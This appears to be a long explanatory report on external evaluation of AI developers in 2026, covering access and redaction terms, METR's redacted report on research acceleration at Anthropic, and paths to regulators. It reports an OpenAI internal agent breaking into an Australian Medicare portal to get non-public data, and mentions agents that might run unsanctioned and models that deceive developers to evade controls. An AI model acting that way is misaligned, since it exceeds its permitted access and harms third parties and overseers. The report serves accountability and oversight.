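An agreement has to specify which systems and records the evaluator can see. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. It offered them source code, training data, monitoring systems and saved versions of models from different stages of training, depending on what each assessment needed, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Two Reuters reports differ on the limits of METR's access to Anthropic. The one on NDTV listed customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as off limits, while CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* said Anthropic could remove these items from METR's reports. The difference in wording matters because an evaluator who has seen a model's architecture can take it into account in her conclusions even if she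 can't describe it, whereas one who hasn't seen it may not realise that it is relevant.

Records seldom explain why a manager overruled a warning, so the evaluator also needs to interview staff in private. In a proposal of 14 October, METR asked developers to allow such interviews. Employees need to know that they may speak freely, especially at OpenAI, which had just dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute partly about contact with outside groups. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

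Apollo Research tests whether models secretly work against their developers. Its agreement with OpenAI bars it from publishing information that employees gave it in discussion unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule is reasonable because an engineer may misunderstand a project she doesn't work on. But OpenAI will also hear about any remark that Apollo wants to publish and can't confirm by other means, and an employee who expects that may say less.

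The choice of questions limits what an evaluator can find. Apollo will assess four claims, including that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. METR's agreement with OpenAI confines its first assessment to the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run, so it could discover misbehaviour there that nobody had anticipated, but it could not discover misbehaviour in other runs.

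The parties also have to agree on who decides whether a report is published. A company with a right of approval can block a report, while one with only a redaction right can remove parts of it. A narrow redaction right might cover little besides customer data, but a right to remove anything that isn't already public could cover nearly all the evidence.

Readers also need to know whether the company has used its right to redact the report. If the evaluator can't disclose redactions, a report missing its most important evidence may look complete.

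The table compares the main agreements of 2026. A dash marks a term missing from the accounts named in the text.

| Agreement | Evaluators and access | Who controls publication | Redactions, and what readers learn about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March | METR; each company's most capable internal model and other non-public information | METR, though a company could leave silently before clearing its information for release | Any non-public information about the company; METR disclosed a redaction if it judged it highly relevant |
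| OpenAI summer pilot, 21 July to 11 August | One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research; code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI received a 61-page report; the public got a broad summary | Sensitive information; the evaluators could not disclose redactions independently |
| Inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, published 26 August | METR, with an OpenAI researcher assigned to work with it | METR published a report | — |
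| Study of AI research at Anthropic, 12 August to 29 October | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people; internal data and about 15 interviews | METR | Any non-public information; METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted, and whether its findings depended on what was missing |
| Anthropic, first tier, October | SecureBio and others; narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve | — |
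| Anthropic, second tier, October | More information than the first tier | The evaluator | Limited redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier, October | Six METR staff; roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | METR | Narrowly defined categories; METR can challenge them in public |
| OpenAI and Apollo, November | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo, in two reports | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo can explain how its absence affects the conclusions |
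| OpenAI and METR, November | Models and records from one training run | — | — |
| OpenAI and Goodfire, November | Researchers who study the inner workings of models | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some | — |

OpenAI's fourth assessor is Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems.

### How the terms changed during 2026

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers let METR test their internal models and read the models' unedited chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public details it could disclose. It then wrote a public report, which the companies saw in draft a week before publication but had no right to approve. This gave METR more independence than it had under some earlier agreements, which required a company's approval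 before METR could publish its evaluation.

The companies got generous terms too. Any of them could have withdrawn without public notice at any time before it cleared its information for release, even after reading what METR had written about it. Readers can see that four companies stayed but can't tell whether another withdrew. The option to withdraw also gave each company some influence while it stayed, because METR would have lost part of its study if one had left.

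METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the study's design and which redactions it resisted. It left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main question. It also avoided inviting comparisons between companies, so readers could learn little about which was the least careful. METR stands by its overall conclusion that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started to run on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made such an operation very hard to stop.

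The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gave readers more information. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents, METR published the questions that an outside investigation of such an incident should answer and the access it might require (METR, *Updates*). METR's report on the agents' behaviour followed on 26 August. The investigators published their methods but not their prompts or code. In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR, maintains that anyone who reads the report carefully can interpret the incident about as well as she can. She is not a neutral judge of her employer's work, but other researchers can test her claim by reading the report and saying where they disagree with it.

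The summer pilot ran at the same company in the same weeks, but on much tighter terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* explains that OpenAI's staff accompanied the two researchers on site and that their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. The researchers agreed to publish only a broad summary, which appeared on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI told them it had fixed the problems affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this. If an agreement ends with the report, there may be nobody outside the company to check the fixes.

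One likely reason for the difference is that the attack was already public and had an outside victim, while the pilot examined a security system whose details could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep the details secret, but it doesn't explain why the evaluators could not even say that OpenAI had removed something.

Publication was still in dispute in October, when Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced its three tiers in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In the first tier, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom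 after that review. Only METR has reached the third tier, where Anthropic can't veto its findings about risks, incidents and practices.

### The White House accord and OpenAI's promise

In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI and the other signatories pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators", as Anthropic describes it. The one-page accord gives companies wide discretion over what an auditor sees and whether to publish the result. Evaluators of AI companies do not yet have standards comparable to those of financial auditors, who work to published standards and sign opinions in a form that investors recognise.

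OpenAI presented its November agreements with Apollo and METR as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. Apollo's team will work inside OpenAI for four months on claims set out in advance, and METR will study one training run. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, finds OpenAI's account plausible, welcomes the agreements and praises the choice of assessors. But he says the agreements do not keep Sam Altman's promise of 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with employee-level access. He hopes OpenAI will treat the pilot as a step towards full access.

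The comparison with Anthropic supports him, at least on breadth of access. METR's team there has roughly the access of an internal risk team and can presumably follow a lead from one project to another. OpenAI called its agreements a first phase, so it may still widen them. A company could also reasonably want to test a limited arrangement before giving outsiders free access to its systems, though Altman made his pledge without that condition.

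### METR's November report on Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published the results of eleven weeks of work at Anthropic on whether AI was speeding up the company's research. METR studied this because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI systems greatly sped up the development of their successors. It examined data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

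METR could state its main conclusions freely. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%, to AI. It also found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months.

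METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The notice quotes Anthropic as explaining that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the missing evidence hard even to describe without revealing it.

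The effect on readers differs from one conclusion to another.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can check | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The benchmark estimate, its margin of error and its sensitivity to the method; the scores of released models | The scores of unreleased models, which outsiders can't run; more detailed estimates |
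| More computing power does not explain the change | METR's reasoning, where it could publish it | Anthropic's internal computing data |
| AI accounts for most of the change | Summaries of staff polls and interviews | Evidence about what exactly is driving the speed-up |
| No significant bottleneck is in sight | METR's account of its own uncertainty | The analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The benchmark estimate is the easiest to examine. METR used an index that combines many test results into a single score, which Anthropic adapted from one by the research group Epoch AI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this last figure is lower because Anthropic's earlier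 scores may have understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. A sceptic can use these published figures to argue that the true acceleration is small.

But she can't repeat the whole analysis, because the case for steady acceleration in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* depends on recent internal models. With only the released models, one could still argue that progress jumped once and then continued at its old rate. If Anthropic releases the internal models, outsiders can test whether the scores hold up.

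The published evidence on AI's contribution is much weaker. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. If AI made everyone 12 times as productive, one might expect progress to have more than doubled. Perhaps people overestimate the help they get, or the extra work runs into delays elsewhere. METR warns that such reports are hard to interpret, and without the redacted evidence readers can't tell how much METR relied on them for its 80% estimate.

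METR's conclusions about bottlenecks are the hardest to judge from outside. METR changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in its current view. This is good evidence that deep access matters, since a shorter study might have stopped at one of the earlier answers. But readers can't see that information, so they can't judge whether METR changed its mind for good reasons.

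Experts might disagree even with all the evidence. METR and Anthropic researchers were both unsure how to fit it together, and most, but not all, of METR's team endorses the estimate of a doubled pace. METR concedes that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Even an honest summary can lose a lot when the evidence is this ambiguous, because another competent team could have read the same documents and reached a different conclusion.

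### The two versions of Anthropic's risk report

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August, so it could compare the company's public and internal statements. Anthropic had publicly acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

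The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it left out the uncertainty, and a reader was unlikely to guess that the figure was so close to two. METR judged that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

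No outsider could have made this comparison from the public version alone. Publishing the result also did not require revealing any research secrets. Checking whether a company's public claims match its private ones may therefore be one of the most useful jobs for an embedded evaluator, even when the company has a broad right to redact.

### Secrets that bear on risk

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on the day METR's report appeared, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the acceleration would be commercially damaging and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worried METR.

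This is a strong argument against publishing a method that a rival could copy. Someone who thinks AI development is already dangerously fast should not want every developer to learn how to double its pace. But information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to assessing the risk, a person familiar with the October negotiations told Reuters. In this case the secret information is largely the same as the evidence evaluators need, because whether progress will speed up further depends on what is causing it now.

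Cotra argues for publishing as much of the empirical evidence as possible, which she calls evidence transparency. For social and legal reasons, developers rarely share detailed information with competitors in private, so they learn how others handle safety mainly from public reports. Outside scientists, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set standards if they had the evidence. Publication would also let people judge the evaluators, who could otherwise base a verdict on a poor investigation without anyone noticing. She accepts that companies will need some redactions.

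Cotra's argument about learning from competitors works better for safety methods than for research methods. The public benefits when developers copy a good way to supervise agents, but may not benefit when they copy a faster way to train models. McCandlish's objection therefore gives Anthropic little reason to redact ordinary safety practices, and Cotra's point about competitors gives it little reason to publish its research techniques. Her point about judging the evaluators applies to both kinds of method, and the redactions do make the evaluators harder to judge.

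Some of this conflict is avoidable, because a fact can be too sensitive for the public but safe to show to a few more people. Anthropic could let a second evaluator read the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR. It could also release the evidence after a fixed period, since a research method no longer needs protection once rivals have discovered it themselves. Neither option would let everyone check the work immediately, and a second evaluator would increase the risk of a leak.

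Developers also worry that evaluators will take secrets to a rival, perhaps by accepting a job there. To address part of this concern, METR checks the backgrounds of new staff, sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and refers to unreleased models by animal code names. Only the researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. Still, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. The incidents seem minor, but every organisation that holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves.

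Such rules also make evaluators less useful to reporters. METR tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on AI companies and to avoid sweeping statements about them. This protects METR's access, but the outsiders who know a company best may be less frank about it with reporters than other outsiders are.

The November report does not show what Anthropic's October terms will produce. McCandlish said the study began well before the embedded-evaluator scheme and was separate from it. The study's agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information, while the October scheme allows redactions only in narrowly defined categories. One category is details of model architecture, and Anthropic also describes information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive. If the categories cover most of what drives progress, METR's future reports could have the same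 gaps. Apollo's reports on OpenAI could have them too, because OpenAI can request the removal of evidence behind a conclusion, though not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and how much they can cover

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them, and a company could favour a lenient evaluator or replace one that embarrassed it. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no payment for this work, although it accepts free use of the companies' models. It also depends on the companies for permission to study their internal systems.

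Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned down the approach. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't treat it as an independent audit.

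METR's record suggests that an evaluator can criticise a company and keep its access. In a May 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other things, it criticised the company's use of a small staff survey. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. But this is one company and one unusually well-known evaluator, and a less prominent group might have lost its access after such a review.

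The number of evaluators is a separate problem. Anthropic compared its scheme to placing permanent inspectors in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected in Global Security Mag that banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he wrote, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both men's firms sell security services, but Krell's objection doesn't depend on his motives.

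The teams are small. The summer pilot at OpenAI took two people three weeks, or about six person-weeks. METR's study of Anthropic's research took about 28 person-weeks. Apollo's six people will put in roughly 100 person-weeks if they work full time for four months.

How much a small team misses depends partly on how it chooses what to read. Suppose a company has ten serious incidents somewhere in its records, and evaluators read a random share of the records, f. The chance that they miss all ten is about:

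(1 − f)^10

Suppose a company's records include ten serious incidents, each in a separate record. Outside evaluators who read a random 5% of the records would miss all ten about 60% of the time. If they read 20%, the chance falls to about 11%. In practice, good evaluators don't read at random when they have a promising lead. Following leads finds more problems, but it can't show how many remain, so a team that wants to reassure the public should also check a random sample and publish its size.

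AI can help evaluators handle the volume of material. METR used its free access to Anthropic's models mostly to analyse data, which probably let its staff cover more than they could have read themselves. An evaluator who does this relies partly on a product of the company she is examining, so she should check some results by hand or with another developer's model.

### What others can do with a redacted report

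A reporter who covers an evaluation should check the terms of access before reading the findings. If the evaluator could not disclose redactions, as in the summer pilot, readers can't take the absence of a redaction notice to mean that nothing was removed. Even a reassuring notice needs careful reading. For the spring report, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but they had removed other supporting details that METR didn't consider important enough to mention.

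A detailed notice can show an official which documents to demand. METR's November table describes important evidence that Anthropic holds and the public can't see. METR can't hand that evidence over, but an official with the right powers could use the table to request it from Anthropic and read it in confidence.

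## Taking a case to officials who can act

Only some officials can make Anthropic hand over the documents behind METR's November report. A senator acting alone can request them by letter, but Anthropic is free to ignore it. A state attorney general can demand them and go to court if Anthropic doesn't provide them. The staff of a government safety institute might understand the documents best but usually have no right to see them. An intermediary who takes a case to an office without the power to act may get only a meeting.

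### What each official can do

The table gives typical powers, though the details vary between states and countries.

| Official | What they can demand | What they can publish | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single legislator | Nothing, though they can ask | Letters, speeches, documents they obtain | Nothing |
| Chair of a congressional committee | Documents and testimony, if the committee's rules allow a subpoena | Hearings, exhibits, reports | Nothing |
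| State attorney general | Documents and testimony in a consumer-protection investigation | Court complaints, settlements | Nothing directly; can ask a court for an injunction and penalties |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Documents, testimony and written answers | Studies, complaints, settlements | Changes in business practice, after a settlement or a legal case |
| Data-protection regulator in the EU | Records, and access to systems that process personal data | Decisions | An end to unlawful processing; fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover |
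| EU AI Office | Documents, and access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it | Decisions of the European Commission | Through the Commission, changes to a model, its withdrawal from the market, and fines of up to 3% of turnover |
| Government safety institute | Usually nothing; developers choose what to share | Test results, often within agreed limits | Nothing |

State attorneys general can ask a court for remedies that few private plaintiffs could win. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of hiding serious risks of ChatGPT from the public. His office announced the case in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In the complaint, his office asks the court to stop the company's practices, end what it calls a public nuisance, and hold Altman personally liable. Florida has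 also opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's possible part in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). OpenAI can contest all of these allegations.

Data-protection regulators can move faster than courts. In March 2023 Italy's regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the company withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it made changes.

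### Why an official takes a case

An official first has to check whether the law gives her authority over what happened. The FTC enforces American law against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it would be interested in a report that a model broke into a stranger's server mainly if consumers were harmed or the developer had made false claims about its safeguards. A data-protection regulator would want to know whose personal data the model read. An intermediary can complain to both about the same incident, leading with different facts in each complaint. But the intermediary shouldn't stretch the facts to fit a law, because the company's lawyers will find the weak point and a court may throw out the case after two years of work.

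The official also needs evidence she can use. A newspaper story with unnamed sources is enough for a public letter, but a lawsuit needs documents that a court will accept and witnesses who will give their names. If a source can't come forward, the intermediary can still list the records the company probably holds, and an official with the right powers can demand copies from the company. The list should be broad enough that the company can't work out who helped write it.

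When victims can be identified, an official has specific people to act for. A state attorney general acts for the residents of one state and a legislator represents one district or state, so an NGO with complaints from across the country should sort them by state and district before contacting officials.

Taking the case must also be politically worthwhile for the official. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an NBC exit poll at the American elections of November 2026, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. That makes AI cases more attractive to politicians than they were a year earlier. But in September President Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", which made it awkward for Republicans to act on them, and governments that want investment from AI companies may prefer not to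 quarrel with them.

### What an official can do short of enforcement

An official's easiest step is to write to the company with specific questions and a deadline for answering them. She can also tell the company to preserve its records. If the company replies, it has committed itself to a version of events that later evidence may contradict. A hearing goes further because executives have to answer follow-up questions, and lying to Congress is a crime. Both steps bring the official publicity, whatever the company answers, so an intermediary should ask her beforehand what she will do if it doesn't answer.

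Legislators can also publish documents that would be risky for anyone else to release. The US Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over what they say in official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a leaked secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and put the rest into its record. The Supreme Court later held that he was immune for what he did at the meeting, but not for arranging for a private company to publish the papers. A senator could put a developer's internal test results into the record in the same way. She should first ask an independent expert whether the results contain anything dangerous, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards.

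An official who lacks the power to act can refer the case to someone who has it. A referral works best in writing, in the form the receiving agency uses to open a case. Otherwise, the agency can truthfully say it never received a complaint, as happened in Australia.

### Officials' response to the Reuters report on Meta

Reuters published Meta's rules for its chatbots on 14 August 2025. The case was easy for officials to take up because Meta had confirmed that the document was real, the possible victims were children, and voters knew the company. Officials took six notable steps in under eleven weeks.

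| Date in 2025 | Who acted | What they did | Could Meta refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a Judiciary subcommittee | Opened an investigation and asked for every version of the rules, and the names of those responsible, by 19 September | Yes, unless the Senate issued a subpoena |
| 18 August | Ken Paxton, attorney general of Texas | Demanded documents from Meta and the chatbot company Character.AI about bots that users might mistake for mental-health care | Only by challenging the demand in court |
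| 25 August | 44 state and territorial attorneys general | Warned Meta and other AI companies that they would answer for knowingly harming children | There was nothing to refuse |
| 11 September | FTC | Ordered seven companies, including Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots | Only by challenging the order |
| 16 September | Hawley's subcommittee | Heard from the parents of three teenagers, two of whom had died after long use of chatbots | There was nothing to refuse |
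| 28 October | Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat | Introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors | Yes, until it became law |

Before any of this, Meta had removed the passages about flirting with children after Reuters asked about them. It announced larger changes later. On 29 August it said it would train its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Meta was also facing lawsuits and more press stories at the time, so these changes can't be credited to any single official.

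Officials mainly widened the inquiry. Reuters had a document about one company, and within a month the FTC was asking seven companies similar questions. But the FTC used its power to study an industry, which doesn't require it to suspect anyone of breaking the law. Such studies rarely lead to quick results. The FTC sent orders to social media companies for a comparable study in December 2020 and published the report in September 2024.

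Progress in Congress was also slow. It is unclear how much Meta gave Hawley of what he asked for. In September 2026, more than ten months after Hawley introduced his bill, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said he hadn't seen "a serious AI bill" reach the House floor (Saxena, 2026). The same source, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that most of another package of AI bills had cleared the House Science Committee in July but had not reached the floor. The package's main safety bill was still waiting for a hearing in a different committee.

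By then some of the officials had turned their attention to OpenAI. Hawley opened an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face in September 2026, and in October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Officials move on quickly, so an intermediary needs something new to show them when the first deadline passes. An NGO could have tested Meta's chatbots again on 19 September 2025 and sent Hawley the results, whether or not Meta had replied to him.

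### The Medicare portal breach

In Australia, OpenAI told the government directly about a breach by one of its agents, and the government delayed telling the public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from official emails and text messages. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026 in Canberra (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

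OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after the attack on Hugging Face led the company to review billions of its agents' past runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It explained that the model had found a way to run instructions on the server without a password. The model had read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

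The email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. Services Australia confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until nine days after the email arrived. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before OpenAI sent the email, according to *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, which staff at the news aggregator HeadTopics compiled with the help of AI.

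The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach from New York on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he told reporters he was deeply disappointed that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". The public had waited 97 days. OpenAI hadn't recorded the incident for up to 54 of those days, then knew about it for at least 29 without telling the agency, and the government had the email for the last 14. Some of those 14 days were spent repairing the portal, and an early announcement could have attracted other attackers. But the messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI would go public before they were ready.

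On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee on AI in Sydney. Altman had declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon apologised and said the company had wanted to understand more before contacting anyone. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when asked why OpenAI hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter for technical people. He said OpenAI now notifies affected organisations even when it doesn't fully understand an incident, and had recently alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

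Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent its email. This is the best point in OpenAI's favour, because a government that severely punishes a company for a late confession may lead other companies to say nothing. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome a legal duty to report incidents because it would set clear expectations. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

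### Findings and consequences in Australia

Albanese said in September that the government's inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). The Australian Federal Police later told the parliamentary committee that they had opened no investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, even though the prime minister had denounced the breach before the world's press. According to HeadTopics, the agent broke no current law, but no court has decided the question, and Albanese avoided it when a reporter asked him. Hacking laws usually require a person to intend the access, and OpenAI says it did not intend any.

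On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies that don't quickly notify the government of cybersecurity incidents or that refuse independent checks of their models. The review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent an AI model from causing harm. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese went further and said national standards due by the end of the year would make notification compulsory. The government expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

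The government published the recommendations but not the report or its findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Marles said the report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", but nobody outside the government can check that claim. The portal's own defences had missed the breach, though Marles may well be right about the country as a whole.

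Much of what the public knows about the government's delays comes from Fatima Payman, a senator outside the governing party who has no power over OpenAI. At her request, the minister for government services released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. They showed that nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard of the breach. A legislator who can obtain government documents may be as useful to a reporter as a regulator who can obtain documents from the company.

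### Formal channels for members of the public

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to run a channel through which developers and the public can report a "critical safety incident". A report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Few incidents will qualify, because the law covers only death or injury caused by the theft of a model's weights or by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk that comes to pass, and a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in this way, which an outsider could not know.

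The office must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. California's public-records law doesn't cover the reports, although the office can share them with other authorities. From January 2027, it must publish an anonymised summary each year. Confidentiality should encourage developers to be candid, but an NGO that files a report may never learn what happened to it. The NGO should still report a qualifying incident so that officials can't later say nobody told them, and it should keep a copy that it can publish.

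Under the EU AI Act, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has broken the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which checks whether products follow the law. The authority must take complaints into account, but the Act doesn't guarantee a decision on them. These authorities mainly deal with finished AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Complaints about the general-purpose model underneath go to the AI Office, but only companies that build products on the model have a formal right under the Act to make them. An NGO could help such a company prepare its complaint, though a company that depends on a developer's model may be reluctant to accuse the developer.

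A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, though it does not have to. Outsiders can't issue an alert, but they can send the panel evidence, preferably with the tests written up so that an expert can repeat them.

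Where a harm involves personal data, Europe's older data-protection law gives complainants more rights than the AI Act does. The regulator must handle the complaint, and a complainant who hears nothing about its progress or outcome for three months can take the regulator to court. A family that wants answers about a chatbot's use of a child's conversations may therefore do better to complain under data-protection law.

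### The Midas Project's complaint about OpenAI

In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI's framework calls for special safeguards against deception and sabotage by models with high cybersecurity risk. The new model had reached that risk level, and the group, relying entirely on OpenAI's own publications, said the company didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. Fortune (2026) reported that the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

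OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune, the company had written in the safety report released with the model that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cybersecurity risk was combined with the ability to work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project answered that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

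Both sides have a point. AI technology changes quickly, and a developer may not notice a gap in its safety framework until it has a model that the wording doesn't clearly cover. But a promise protects nobody if the company can decide what it means just when it might otherwise be breaking it. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version, with reasons, within 30 days. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI explained its framework or changed it.

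Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. His office told Fortune it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". It is unclear whether he pursued the allegation. Prosecutors often decline to confirm investigations, so the lack of an announcement doesn't mean he rejected it. The group could not have used the state's public reporting channel, which takes reports of safety incidents, not broken promises. But publishing the allegation made OpenAI state publicly how it interprets its framework, and anyone can now hold the company to that interpretation when it releases its next model.

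### The FTC's investigation of 2026

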